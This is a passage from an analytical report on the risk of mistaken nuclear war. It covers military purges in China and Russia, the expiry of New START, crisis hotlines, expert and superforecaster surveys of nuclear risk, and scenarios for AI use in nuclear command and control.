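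The purge may also make Xi more cautious for a time. Christensen thinks that Xi's lack of faith in his generals helps deter an invasion of Taiwan, though not a blockade, which would be much easier. But the danger could grow later. Wuthnow expects the new generation of commanders to be better educated and more confident, but perhaps too weak politically to push back if Xi becomes as optimistic about a war as Putin was before he invaded Ukraine. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, which Erickson (2025) discusses, similarly forecast short-term disruption but said a more proficient force might emerge.

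#### Evidence from exercises

Military exercises are one of the few places where outsiders can look for an effect on performance. Bonny Lin of CSIS found that in 2024 China began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of a Taiwanese action it objected to. In 2025 it took 19 days to begin the April exercise and 12 to begin the December one. The April exercise was also smaller and looked hastily planned, and the command responsible for Taiwan had just lost its commander. Xi appointed a new one in December, and a larger, well-organised exercise began seven days later.

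The delays are observed, but four exercises is a very small sample, and Lin accepts that Beijing may have waited for political reasons. By contrast, Suyash Desai found that the number of exercises each year on the Indian border stayed roughly constant despite several purges. He concludes that the institution is stronger than the people who run it, although he could not measure the quality of the exercises. Routine training is also a poor test of what happens when a warning officer has to contradict a superior.

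China went through similar turmoil after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, when a struggle within the army cut the commission from ten members to four and replaced six of seven regional commanders. The military recovered and later modernised. But China then had a small nuclear force and kept its warheads in storage, so a confused high command had time to resolve its problems. During the present turmoil, China is building a force that can launch on warning, which allows much less time.

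#### New appointments

Xi has been refilling posts below the commission. On July 3, 2026, he promoted the air force commander and the officer in charge of discipline inspection for the whole military to general, according to China Military's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026). A month later, many senior posts still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). By September, dozens of second-line officers had moved into important jobs.

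In November, The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) named new heads of the regional theatre commands. Observers had identified them from insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing. A rival trying to judge who would advise Xi in a crisis has to rely on clues like these.

Xi has not refilled the commission. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported the formal removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu from the state commission on August 28, and the party expelled both men in September. In October the party promoted Zhang Shengmin to its Politburo, but he was still the commission's only member besides Xi, as ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) noted. Char does not expect Xi to fill the empty seats before the party congress in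 late 2027.

Even then, the new members will have less experience. Taylor Fravel of MIT calculates in the CSIS collection that 38 officers have gone from the grade just below the commission and 56 from the grade below that, which would normally supply their replacements. Officers typically serve three to five years in each grade, so Xi must either wait or promote people early. A commander with a year in the job may follow procedure well, but he has had less time to learn which alarms tend to be false.

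### Russia, Pakistan and France

On February 21, 2022, three days before the invasion of Ukraine, Russian television showed Vladimir Putin asking his security council one by one whether to recognise two breakaway regions. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly, and a flustered Naryshkin endorsed a different policy. The public rarely sees a senior official's fear of giving the wrong answer. Putin then started a war on badly mistaken assumptions, which makes Russia the strongest evidence of a link between weak checks and miscalculation, though in a conventional war.

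Putin misjudged in 2022 whether Ukrainians would fight, but he has been more careful with nuclear weapons. He has threatened to use them, and in November 2024 he widened the conditions under which Russian doctrine allows their use, but he has not used them despite several serious setbacks in Ukraine. In a nuclear alarm, he would instead have to judge sensor reports, and nobody outside Russia knows how freely his officers would tell him if they doubted those reports.

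In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament passed a constitutional amendment that concentrated military power in the army chief, Asim Munir. The amendment made him head of all the armed forces as well and gave him lifelong immunity from prosecution. It abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, which had a role in overseeing nuclear forces. It also created a commander for those forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation.

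Supporters can argue that one clear chain of command works better in a short war than several rival services. The army already dominated nuclear policy before the amendment, so the amendment may change little in practice. Although the concentration of authority is observed, its link to miscalculation is an inference that depends on whether air force and navy officers can still challenge an army assessment, for instance about what kind of missile is approaching an air base.

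The French president, like the American one, can order nuclear use alone. French politics have been turbulent, and parliament brought down two governments between December 2024 and September 2025, but those votes also show that parliament can still check the government. The president has not purged the officers who run the nuclear forces, and there are not the same signs as in the United States that advisers lose their jobs for disagreeing. A future president could change this quickly, because French law also gives advisers no veto.

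### The end of New START

Agreements between rivals help leaders avoid miscalculation by giving them information about the other side's weapons. Until it expired on February 5, 2026, New START provided more of this information than any other treaty in force, although the two sides had stopped sharing much of it long before.

| What New START provided | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| A limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side | Ended in February 2026 |
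| Up to 18 on-site inspections a year | Stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed |
| Detailed data on each side's forces twice a year | Stopped in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation |
| Advance notice of ballistic missile launches | Continues under a separate agreement from 1988 |

In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the warhead limit for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments did not reach a formal agreement before the treaty expired. Soon afterwards, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but there are no inspections to verify this.

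Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, which inspectors used to check. Planners who cannot verify a number tend to assume a high one, and a leader who overestimates the other side's warheads may also overestimate the chance that that side's first strike would succeed. In the strike-or-wait model, that could raise p, the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack. The loss of information is observed and its effect on p is a reasonable inference, but nobody has yet identified a decision that changed because the treaty lapsed.

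The 2026 conference to review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to agree on a final document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Russia blocked the 2022 document over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its forces had seized. The treaty remains in force without such a document, but repeated failure is a sign that nuclear-armed states find it harder to agree even on a text that commits them to little. Because the conference has no function in a crisis, its failure has a weaker link to miscalculation than any other sign in this section. The more plausible danger is that states without nuclear weapons slowly lose faith in the treaty's bargain and more of them decide to build their own.

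### Crisis channels that still work

Communication channels between rivals have survived better than treaties. Washington and Moscow still have the hotline they set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and centres in both capitals that exchange notifications about missile launches. In October 2022, when American officials feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the two defence ministers spoke twice within three days. Russia claimed that Ukraine planned to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb", and the American minister told his Russian counterpart that he rejected the claim. On the day New START expired, the two countries announced that they would resume regular high-level military talks, which had stopped in 2021.

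India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on January 1, 2026, as they have every January since 1992. Less than eight months earlier, Indian missiles hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. The lists make it easier for the two countries to keep their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

Channels between the United States and China have been the least reliable. China cut off senior military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The channel failed in a real, if minor, crisis the following February, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call. The two presidents agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023. China has also given notice of some missile launches, including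 a test over the Pacific in September 2024, though no treaty obliges it to.

Dismissals on both sides have since removed many of the people who used these contacts. General Brown and General Liu held the first senior conversation after the break, by video, in December 2023. Trump dismissed Brown 14 months later, and Liu is one of the two generals the Chinese party expelled in September 2026. The Straits Times reports that the vacancies on China's commission could keep hampering contacts with foreign militaries. Successors can use the same phone lines, but in a crisis they may be talking to strangers and have little basis for judging whether a reassurance is true.

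## Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts and scenarios

Forecasters have tried to estimate how likely nuclear war is and how much a more reliable communication line between leaders would reduce the risk. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, ran the survey jointly.

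### The chance of a catastrophe by 2045

Between March and May 2024, participants estimated the chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. Most spent hours making their forecasts and writing their reasons.

| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Median as a yearly chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
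| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the US public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% |

(The last column assumes the same chance in each of 21 years.)

The experts disagreed with one another more than the two medians show. A quarter of them gave a probability of 1 per cent or less, no higher than the typical superforecaster's, while another quarter gave at least 18.5 per cent. People with high forecasts pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, new military technology and the loss of arms control. People with low forecasts cited deterrence, and some noted that killing 10 million people would require attacks on several major cities.

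These forecasts are low compared with the fault-tree model of Barrett and colleagues, which covers only mistaken launches between the United States and Russia. Its median of 0.9 per cent a year would add up to about 17 per cent over 21 years. When the model assumes that leaders never believe a peacetime alarm, the median is 0.3 per cent a year, or about 6 per cent over the same period. Some mistaken launches would kill fewer than 10 million people, but the experts' 5 per cent also covers deliberate wars and every other pair of rivals.

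Participants also estimated the chance of three kinds of nuclear detonation before 2030 and how each would change their forecast for 2045. A detonation is "inadvertent" if a country launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack.

| Detonation before 2030 | Chance, experts | Effect on forecast, experts | Chance, superforecasters | Effect on forecast, superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
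| Deliberate | 1% | 4 times higher | 0.5% | 6.7 times higher |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 3 times higher | 0.1% | 3 times higher |
| Accidental | 1% | No change | 0.05% | No change |

Experts consider a mistaken attack about as likely as a deliberate one, while superforecasters consider it a fifth as likely. Multiplying the chance of each kind of attack by its effect suggests that mistakes account for about half of the danger in the experts' forecasts and 8 per cent in the superforecasters'. These shares are approximate because they combine medians from different people, but the large gap between them matters for any argument about AI and weak institutions, because both mainly affect the chance of a mistake.

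Conventional war was the other main influence on the forecast. The typical expert saw a 5 per cent chance that, by 2030, fighting between the United States and Russia would kill more than 500 people in a year, and would triple the forecast if that happened. Experts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 25 per cent, and an invasion would roughly double the forecast.

The strike-or-wait model implies that a first strike would be more tempting if missile submarines became easier to detect, but the median forecast did not change if this happened by 2030. Many individuals changed their forecasts, but in different directions. Some may have reasoned that an attacker might still be unable to find all the submarines at once.

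### Which policies forecasters think would help

In a second survey, between June and August 2024, almost all of the same people estimated the effects of six general policies. Williams and colleagues told them to count only the effects that a policy itself would cause, and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between the countries.

| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
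| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Fail-safe reviews in all nuclear-armed states | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command by five powers, with a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| End of the US president's sole authority | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
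| Treaty against producing material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

(The five powers are the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom.)

These reductions are relative, so the crisis network would lower a forecast of 5 per cent to 3.75 per cent. If the six policies worked independently, the experts' estimates would imply a combined reduction of about 65 per cent. The experts instead estimated 50 per cent for the full set, which suggests that they expect some of the policies to prevent the same wars.

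Supporters of the crisis network often cited the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders struggled to exchange messages quickly. Sceptics replied that states sometimes ignore the hotlines they already have, and that a leader could use a new one to mislead. Sceptics of fail-safe reviews said that governments already review their own systems and that most of the danger comes from deliberate use. The second objection is much stronger if the superforecasters are right that mistaken attacks are so rare.

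Forecasters did not expect governments to do much of this. A policy that would cut the risk by 25 per cent, but has only a 15 per cent chance of adoption, lowers the expected risk by about 4 per cent. Experts thought a $500 million campaign would raise the chance of adoption from 15 to 25 per cent for a crisis network and from 15 to 30 per cent for fail-safe reviews. They rated the AI policy the most likely of the six to be adopted, but two years later the Arms Control Association found no active talks on putting human control into practice.

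About one in ten participants thought that ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk by slowing the American response or making deterrence less credible. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which announces a later seminar on the same survey, describes sole authority and no-first-use pledges as relatively unimportant. It reports the same medians, so it is not an independent forecast.

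The survey covered 23 policies, including 17 for particular rivalries. None would directly protect an officer who tells a leader that a warning looks wrong, though a good fail-safe review might recommend such protection. Apart from that possibility, the survey includes no estimate of how much candid advice might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

### How far to trust the forecasts

*Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war as largely intuitive and notes that they range from zero to certainty. History does little to narrow the range. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe since 1945 had been 0.24 per cent, the experts' figure, the world would have had an 82 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years. At the superforecasters' figure of 0.05 per cent, the chance would have been 96 per cent. The absence of a catastrophe therefore favours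 the superforecasters' figure by less than 1.2 to one.

Earlier forecasts also seem inconsistent with later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1.8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, or about 0.06 per cent a year. Two years later, superforecasters gave a slightly lower yearly chance to an event that needed only 10 million deaths. Any war that killed a tenth of humanity would also kill more than 10 million people, so the second figure should have been higher. Differences between the two groups may explain some of the discrepancy, as may the widespread fear in 2022 that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. But forecasters may also find it hard to distinguish between very small probabilities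 of very large disasters.

Participants in the tournament disagreed about which base rate to start from. Some started from zero past nuclear catastrophes, while others counted the bombings of 1945 as one or two uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice alone could change an estimate tenfold. Others counted near misses and guessed how likely each had been to end in war, but historians still dispute such judgements about 1983.

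In the 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues also asked everyone to predict the experts' median forecast. The third of experts whose predictions were least accurate had themselves given a median forecast of 25 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the most accurate third. This does not prove the high forecasts wrong, because people tend to assume that others agree with them, so anyone with an extreme view will probably predict the median badly.

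Forecasters have underestimated **AI progress**. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports similar surprises on three other AI tests. The same forecasters expected too much progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

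How much underestimating AI progress matters for a nuclear forecast depends on how the forecaster thinks AI affects the risk. Suppose a forecaster put the risk of nuclear war at 1 per cent, gave AI a 10 per cent chance of advancing as fast as it has, and believed that this would double the risk compared with slower progress. Once they learn how fast AI has advanced, they should raise their forecast to about 1.8 per cent. If they believed that fast progress would halve the risk, perhaps through better warning, they should lower it to about 0.5 per cent. Underestimating AI is therefore a reason for less confidence in the nuclear forecasts, but it does not show whether they are too low or too high.

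Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions with known answers so far. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, though the group's median forecast was more accurate than individuals' forecasts. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so a superforecaster's record is not a strong reason to prefer an estimate of 1 per cent to one of 5 per cent.

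The survey's forecasts also predate the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, the end of New START, the war with Iran and most of the purge in China. Other developments since the survey include a defence pact between Saudi Arabia and nuclear-armed Pakistan, and renewed interest in nuclear weapons among some states that have none (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025).

Participants already expected some of this, however. The 25 experts who considered a successor to New START thought it would cut the risk by 20 per cent but had only a 20 per cent chance of happening. Someone with those beliefs and a forecast of 5 per cent should raise it only to about 5.2 per cent on learning that there will be no such treaty. The purges and dismissals could justify a larger change if few participants expected them.

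In 2024, experts gave Iran a 25 per cent chance of acquiring a nuclear weapon by 2030 and said that if it did, their forecast of a catastrophe would rise by half. Newer forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site, put the chance of a new nuclear-armed state by 2030 at 55 per cent and the chance of at least ten nuclear-armed states by 2035 at 80 per cent. If these forecasts are right, the risk from the spread of nuclear weapons has grown.

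The survey also had few participants from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East, and most participants worked at universities or think tanks. So hardly any of them had probably watched Russian or Chinese officials decide what to tell their leaders.

### Small disagreements that multiply

A different method shows where some of the disagreement comes from. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) describes three workshops the Carnegie Endowment held in 2024, one each on North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Each workshop used four imaginary crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths.

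Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate from each step to the next. The steps were 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and finally a nuclear attack on a US state. Participants could also add paths that skipped steps.

The participants' estimates of the last outcome differed enormously. For one crisis with China, one participant's numbers implied a chance of about one in 11, while another's implied less than one in 100 billion billion. Part of the reason is that the final chance comes from multiplying the chances of five steps, which magnifies disagreements about each step. If one person puts each step at 10 per cent and another puts each at 1 per cent, their final estimates are one in 100,000 and one in 10 billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

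Participants also disagreed about the path to all-out war. Each person's numbers typically implied a 70 to 75 per cent chance that such a war would take one particular path, even though most had said in discussion that escalation was hard to predict. For every crisis, participants were split between at least five favourite paths. These can't all be right, so many participants were overconfident. Unlike in the larger survey, specialists were no more pessimistic than forecasters.

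About two-thirds of the answers were optimistic in that they implied a nuclear war would most likely stop after the adversary's first use in the region, and that spreading to the United States was the least likely outcome. If that is right, a mistaken or desperate first use might well kill fewer than 10 million people.

The estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by then. Efforts to prevent escalation would therefore have to begin while the crisis still looked minor. Kwong and colleagues think policymakers have neglected this step. Most participants favoured hotlines but warned that an adversary might refuse to answer, that fighting could cut the lines, and that leaders might not trust what they heard.

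Leaders act on such estimates. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies estimated in autumn 2022 that Vladimir Putin was 50 per cent likely to use battlefield nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Kwong and colleagues want agencies to show leaders the full range of individual estimates behind such a figure, and suggest that leaders ask each adviser separately how escalation would happen. Both ideas depend on advisers being willing to disagree in front of the leader, and some may prefer to hide the uncertainty to make the decision simpler.

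### A forecast of AI in nuclear command

In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022), Wehsener, Walker and colleagues asked a team of Metaculus's most accurate forecasters how likely the United States and China each were to make a neural network, the technology behind most modern AI, an essential part of their nuclear command systems by 2028. Qualifying uses included choosing targets, planning missile paths and removing noise from signals. The median forecast was 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China.

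These numbers look low because the question also required public evidence of the system by 2038. One forecaster thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the United States would use AI in this way and a 35 per cent chance that the public would then find out, which gives 21 per cent. The same forecaster thought China was more likely to do so, at 70 per cent, but less likely to be found out, at 15 per cent, which gives about 10 per cent. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, and American specialists said in early 2026 that some parts of the command system already included some form of AI.

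### Four imagined worlds

Unlike forecasts, scenarios describe what could happen without saying how likely it is. RAND held scenario workshops with AI and nuclear specialists, looking ahead to 2040, and reported on them in 2018. Some participants thought AI was too immature to matter, some thought it should have no place in nuclear command, and others worried most about an enemy deceiving the AI.

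On April 10, 2025, more than 60 officials, engineers and other specialists met in Washington to discuss four scenarios for 2030. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes the scenarios, which are based on how much nuclear command will use AI and how strong the international norms and agreements on that use will be.

| World | AI in nuclear command | International norms | What could still go wrong |
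| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Stability Zone | Widespread, but with no role in choosing nuclear targets | Strong | People rely too much on AI when a crisis leaves them little time |
| AI Arms Race | Widespread, including targeting that updates itself | None | Errors and deception spread faster than people can step in |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Only in support work such as maintenance and logistics | Fairly strong, but hard to verify | AI slips into intelligence work unnoticed, or rivals abandon restraint |
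| Asymmetric Instability | Limited in the United States and China, extensive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Weak and widely ignored | False alarms in the less careful states, and pressure on the others to catch up |

The fourth world does not fit the two questions neatly because its countries use different amounts of AI, but this also makes it more realistic. A careful state's safety depends partly on how its least careful rival handles warnings.

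At least in its rules, the present looks more like the arms-race scenario than either stable scenario. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*, the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, says that governance and standard testing have not kept up with the spread of advanced AI tools. But governments have shown more restraint over nuclear weapons than the arms-race scenario describes, and none has acknowledged letting AI update a nuclear target list.

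The two stable worlds depend on governments learning from their mistakes. In the first, AI errors nearly lead to nuclear use over Ukraine and Taiwan, after which the United States and China lead nearly all nuclear-armed states into an agreement. In the third, similar near misses lead governments to keep AI out of important tasks. In both worlds, someone in each government must admit that the AI was wrong, and leaders must listen. Sagan's research on American near misses suggests that governments do not reliably learn this way.

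The designers mention "few internal checks" only for Russia, Pakistan and North Korea in the fourth world. They do not consider the possibility that the United States or China signs a good agreement after dismissing the people who would make it work. Governments may also lack the expertise to judge what they are buying. A 2026 survey of 111 national security experts by the same institute found that the US government cannot verify what leading AI companies claim about their systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Many respondents also worried about the government's dependence on those companies for expertise.

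### The same false alarm in two governments

The scenarios therefore need to address a third question, which is whether officers and advisers can doubt a warning and whether the leader will listen to them. Suppose that two governments in the AI Stability Zone use identical software and have signed the same agreement. Each is in a grave crisis with a nuclear rival. A satellite registers sunlight as missile launches, and the software combines this with intelligence reports that already pointed to an attack. Radar would detect real missiles by minute 12, and the leader has until minute 17 to decide.

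| Minute | Government with strong institutions | Government with weak institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The software shows an attack with high confidence | The software shows an attack with high confidence |
| 3 | An experienced analyst checks the sources, finds only one satellite and old intelligence, and reports medium confidence | An analyst whose predecessor lost the job for questioning the software passes on its score |
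| 9 | A general tells the leader that radar should settle the matter within three minutes | A general repeats the score and lists the options for a strike |
| 10 | The leader calls the rival, who answers and denies any attack | Nobody answers the call, because the officers who used to run the line have gone |
| 12 | Radar shows nothing, and the leader waits | The leader has ordered a launch at minute 11 |

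A person made the decision in both cases, so both governments kept to the agreement. The rival's denial is weak evidence, since an attacker would also deny attacking. The lack of any radar detection is much stronger evidence, and in the earlier worked example it lowers the chance of a real attack from 91 to 9 per cent. The first leader benefits from the radar evidence only because a general explained why it was worth waiting three minutes for.

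The second outcome is not inevitable. An isolated leader may distrust the officers who bring the warning, or wait because he is afraid of losing his capital. If his country has submarines that will survive an attack, he gives up little by waiting. The first government could also fail if its analyst stopped checking the software after years of correct answers. Strong institutions make doubts more likely to reach the leader, but they can't guarantee that anyone will have them.

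The forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much weaker institutions could add to the overall risk. If weaker institutions tripled the chance of a mistaken attack and changed nothing else, the experts' forecast of 5 per cent would rise to 10 per cent, because their answers imply that mistakes account for half of the danger. The superforecasters' forecast of 1 per cent would rise only to about 1.2 per cent, because their answers imply that mistakes account for 8 per cent of the danger.

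The tripling is an invented figure, and the calculation leaves out deliberate wars. Weak institutions could also make deliberate wars more likely, for example if flatterers persuade a leader that a conventional war will be short.

### What optimists and pessimists assume

Much of the disagreement about AI and nuclear war is about five assumptions. For each assumption, the last column gives one sign that outsiders could observe.

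| Assumption | Optimists expect | Pessimists expect | Sign to watch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector reliability | Fewer false alarms, and software that shows when sensors disagree | Rare but convincing errors in conditions that nobody tested | Whether contracts require separate sensor readings or accept a single score |
| Time gained or lost | Faster analysis gives leaders more time to think | Faster weapons and rivals use up the minutes saved | Whether exercises practise waiting for confirmation or launching sooner |
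| Survivable forces | Submarines stay hidden, so waiting is safe | Better sensors make leaders fear a disarming strike | Whether navies keep investing in missile submarines or governments rush to replace them |
| Candid advice | Professional officers question bad warnings | Officers protect their careers by staying silent | Whether people who deliver unwelcome assessments keep their jobs |
| Working channels | Rivals talk quickly, as they have in past crises | Calls go unanswered, or leaders do not believe what they hear | How long it takes senior officials to speak after the next incident |

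The optimistic case can hold even if some of the five safeguards fail. A leader with secure submarines has time to find out that a warning is false, so he can avoid a mistaken launch despite poor advice and a faulty detector. A good adviser can make up for software that hides a disagreement between sensors. If each safeguard independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding in a crisis, all five would hold in only about a third of crises, but all five would fail in fewer than one in 1,000.

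Pessimists doubt that the safeguards are independent of one another. One purge can remove both the general who would have questioned a warning and the person the rival knew how to reach. AI can also weaken several safeguards at once if the same advance makes submarines easier to find, speeds up conventional attacks and is used to produce the assessment the leader sees. Optimists and pessimists often disagree mainly about these connections, so someone can accept every optimistic claim about detectors and still be a pessimist.

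Some signs are easier to interpret than others. Contracts are sometimes public. The Pentagon's plan to merge warning data, for example, calls for confidence scores but also for the sources behind them. Exercises are harder to interpret because a government may practise a fast launch to impress a rival without intending to rely on it. A shift from submarines to mobile missiles could reflect fear of new sensors, or merely cost and competition between the navy and the army.

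Candid advice is the hardest to observe because outsiders can see dismissals but cannot count the reports that analysts soften before sending them. If an officer publicly contradicted a leader's claim, turned out to be right and was later promoted, that would be better evidence about candor than any single dismissal.

The state of communication channels is the easiest to check, because governments often announce their talks. Metaculus' *Will diplomatic engagement between the U.S. and China on nuclear risk reduction* (2025) gave a 35 per cent chance in October 2025 that such engagement would increase that year. Announced meetings are an imperfect measure, since officials who meet often can still fail to answer the telephone in a crisis. The number of hours between an incident and the first serious conversation would be a better measure.
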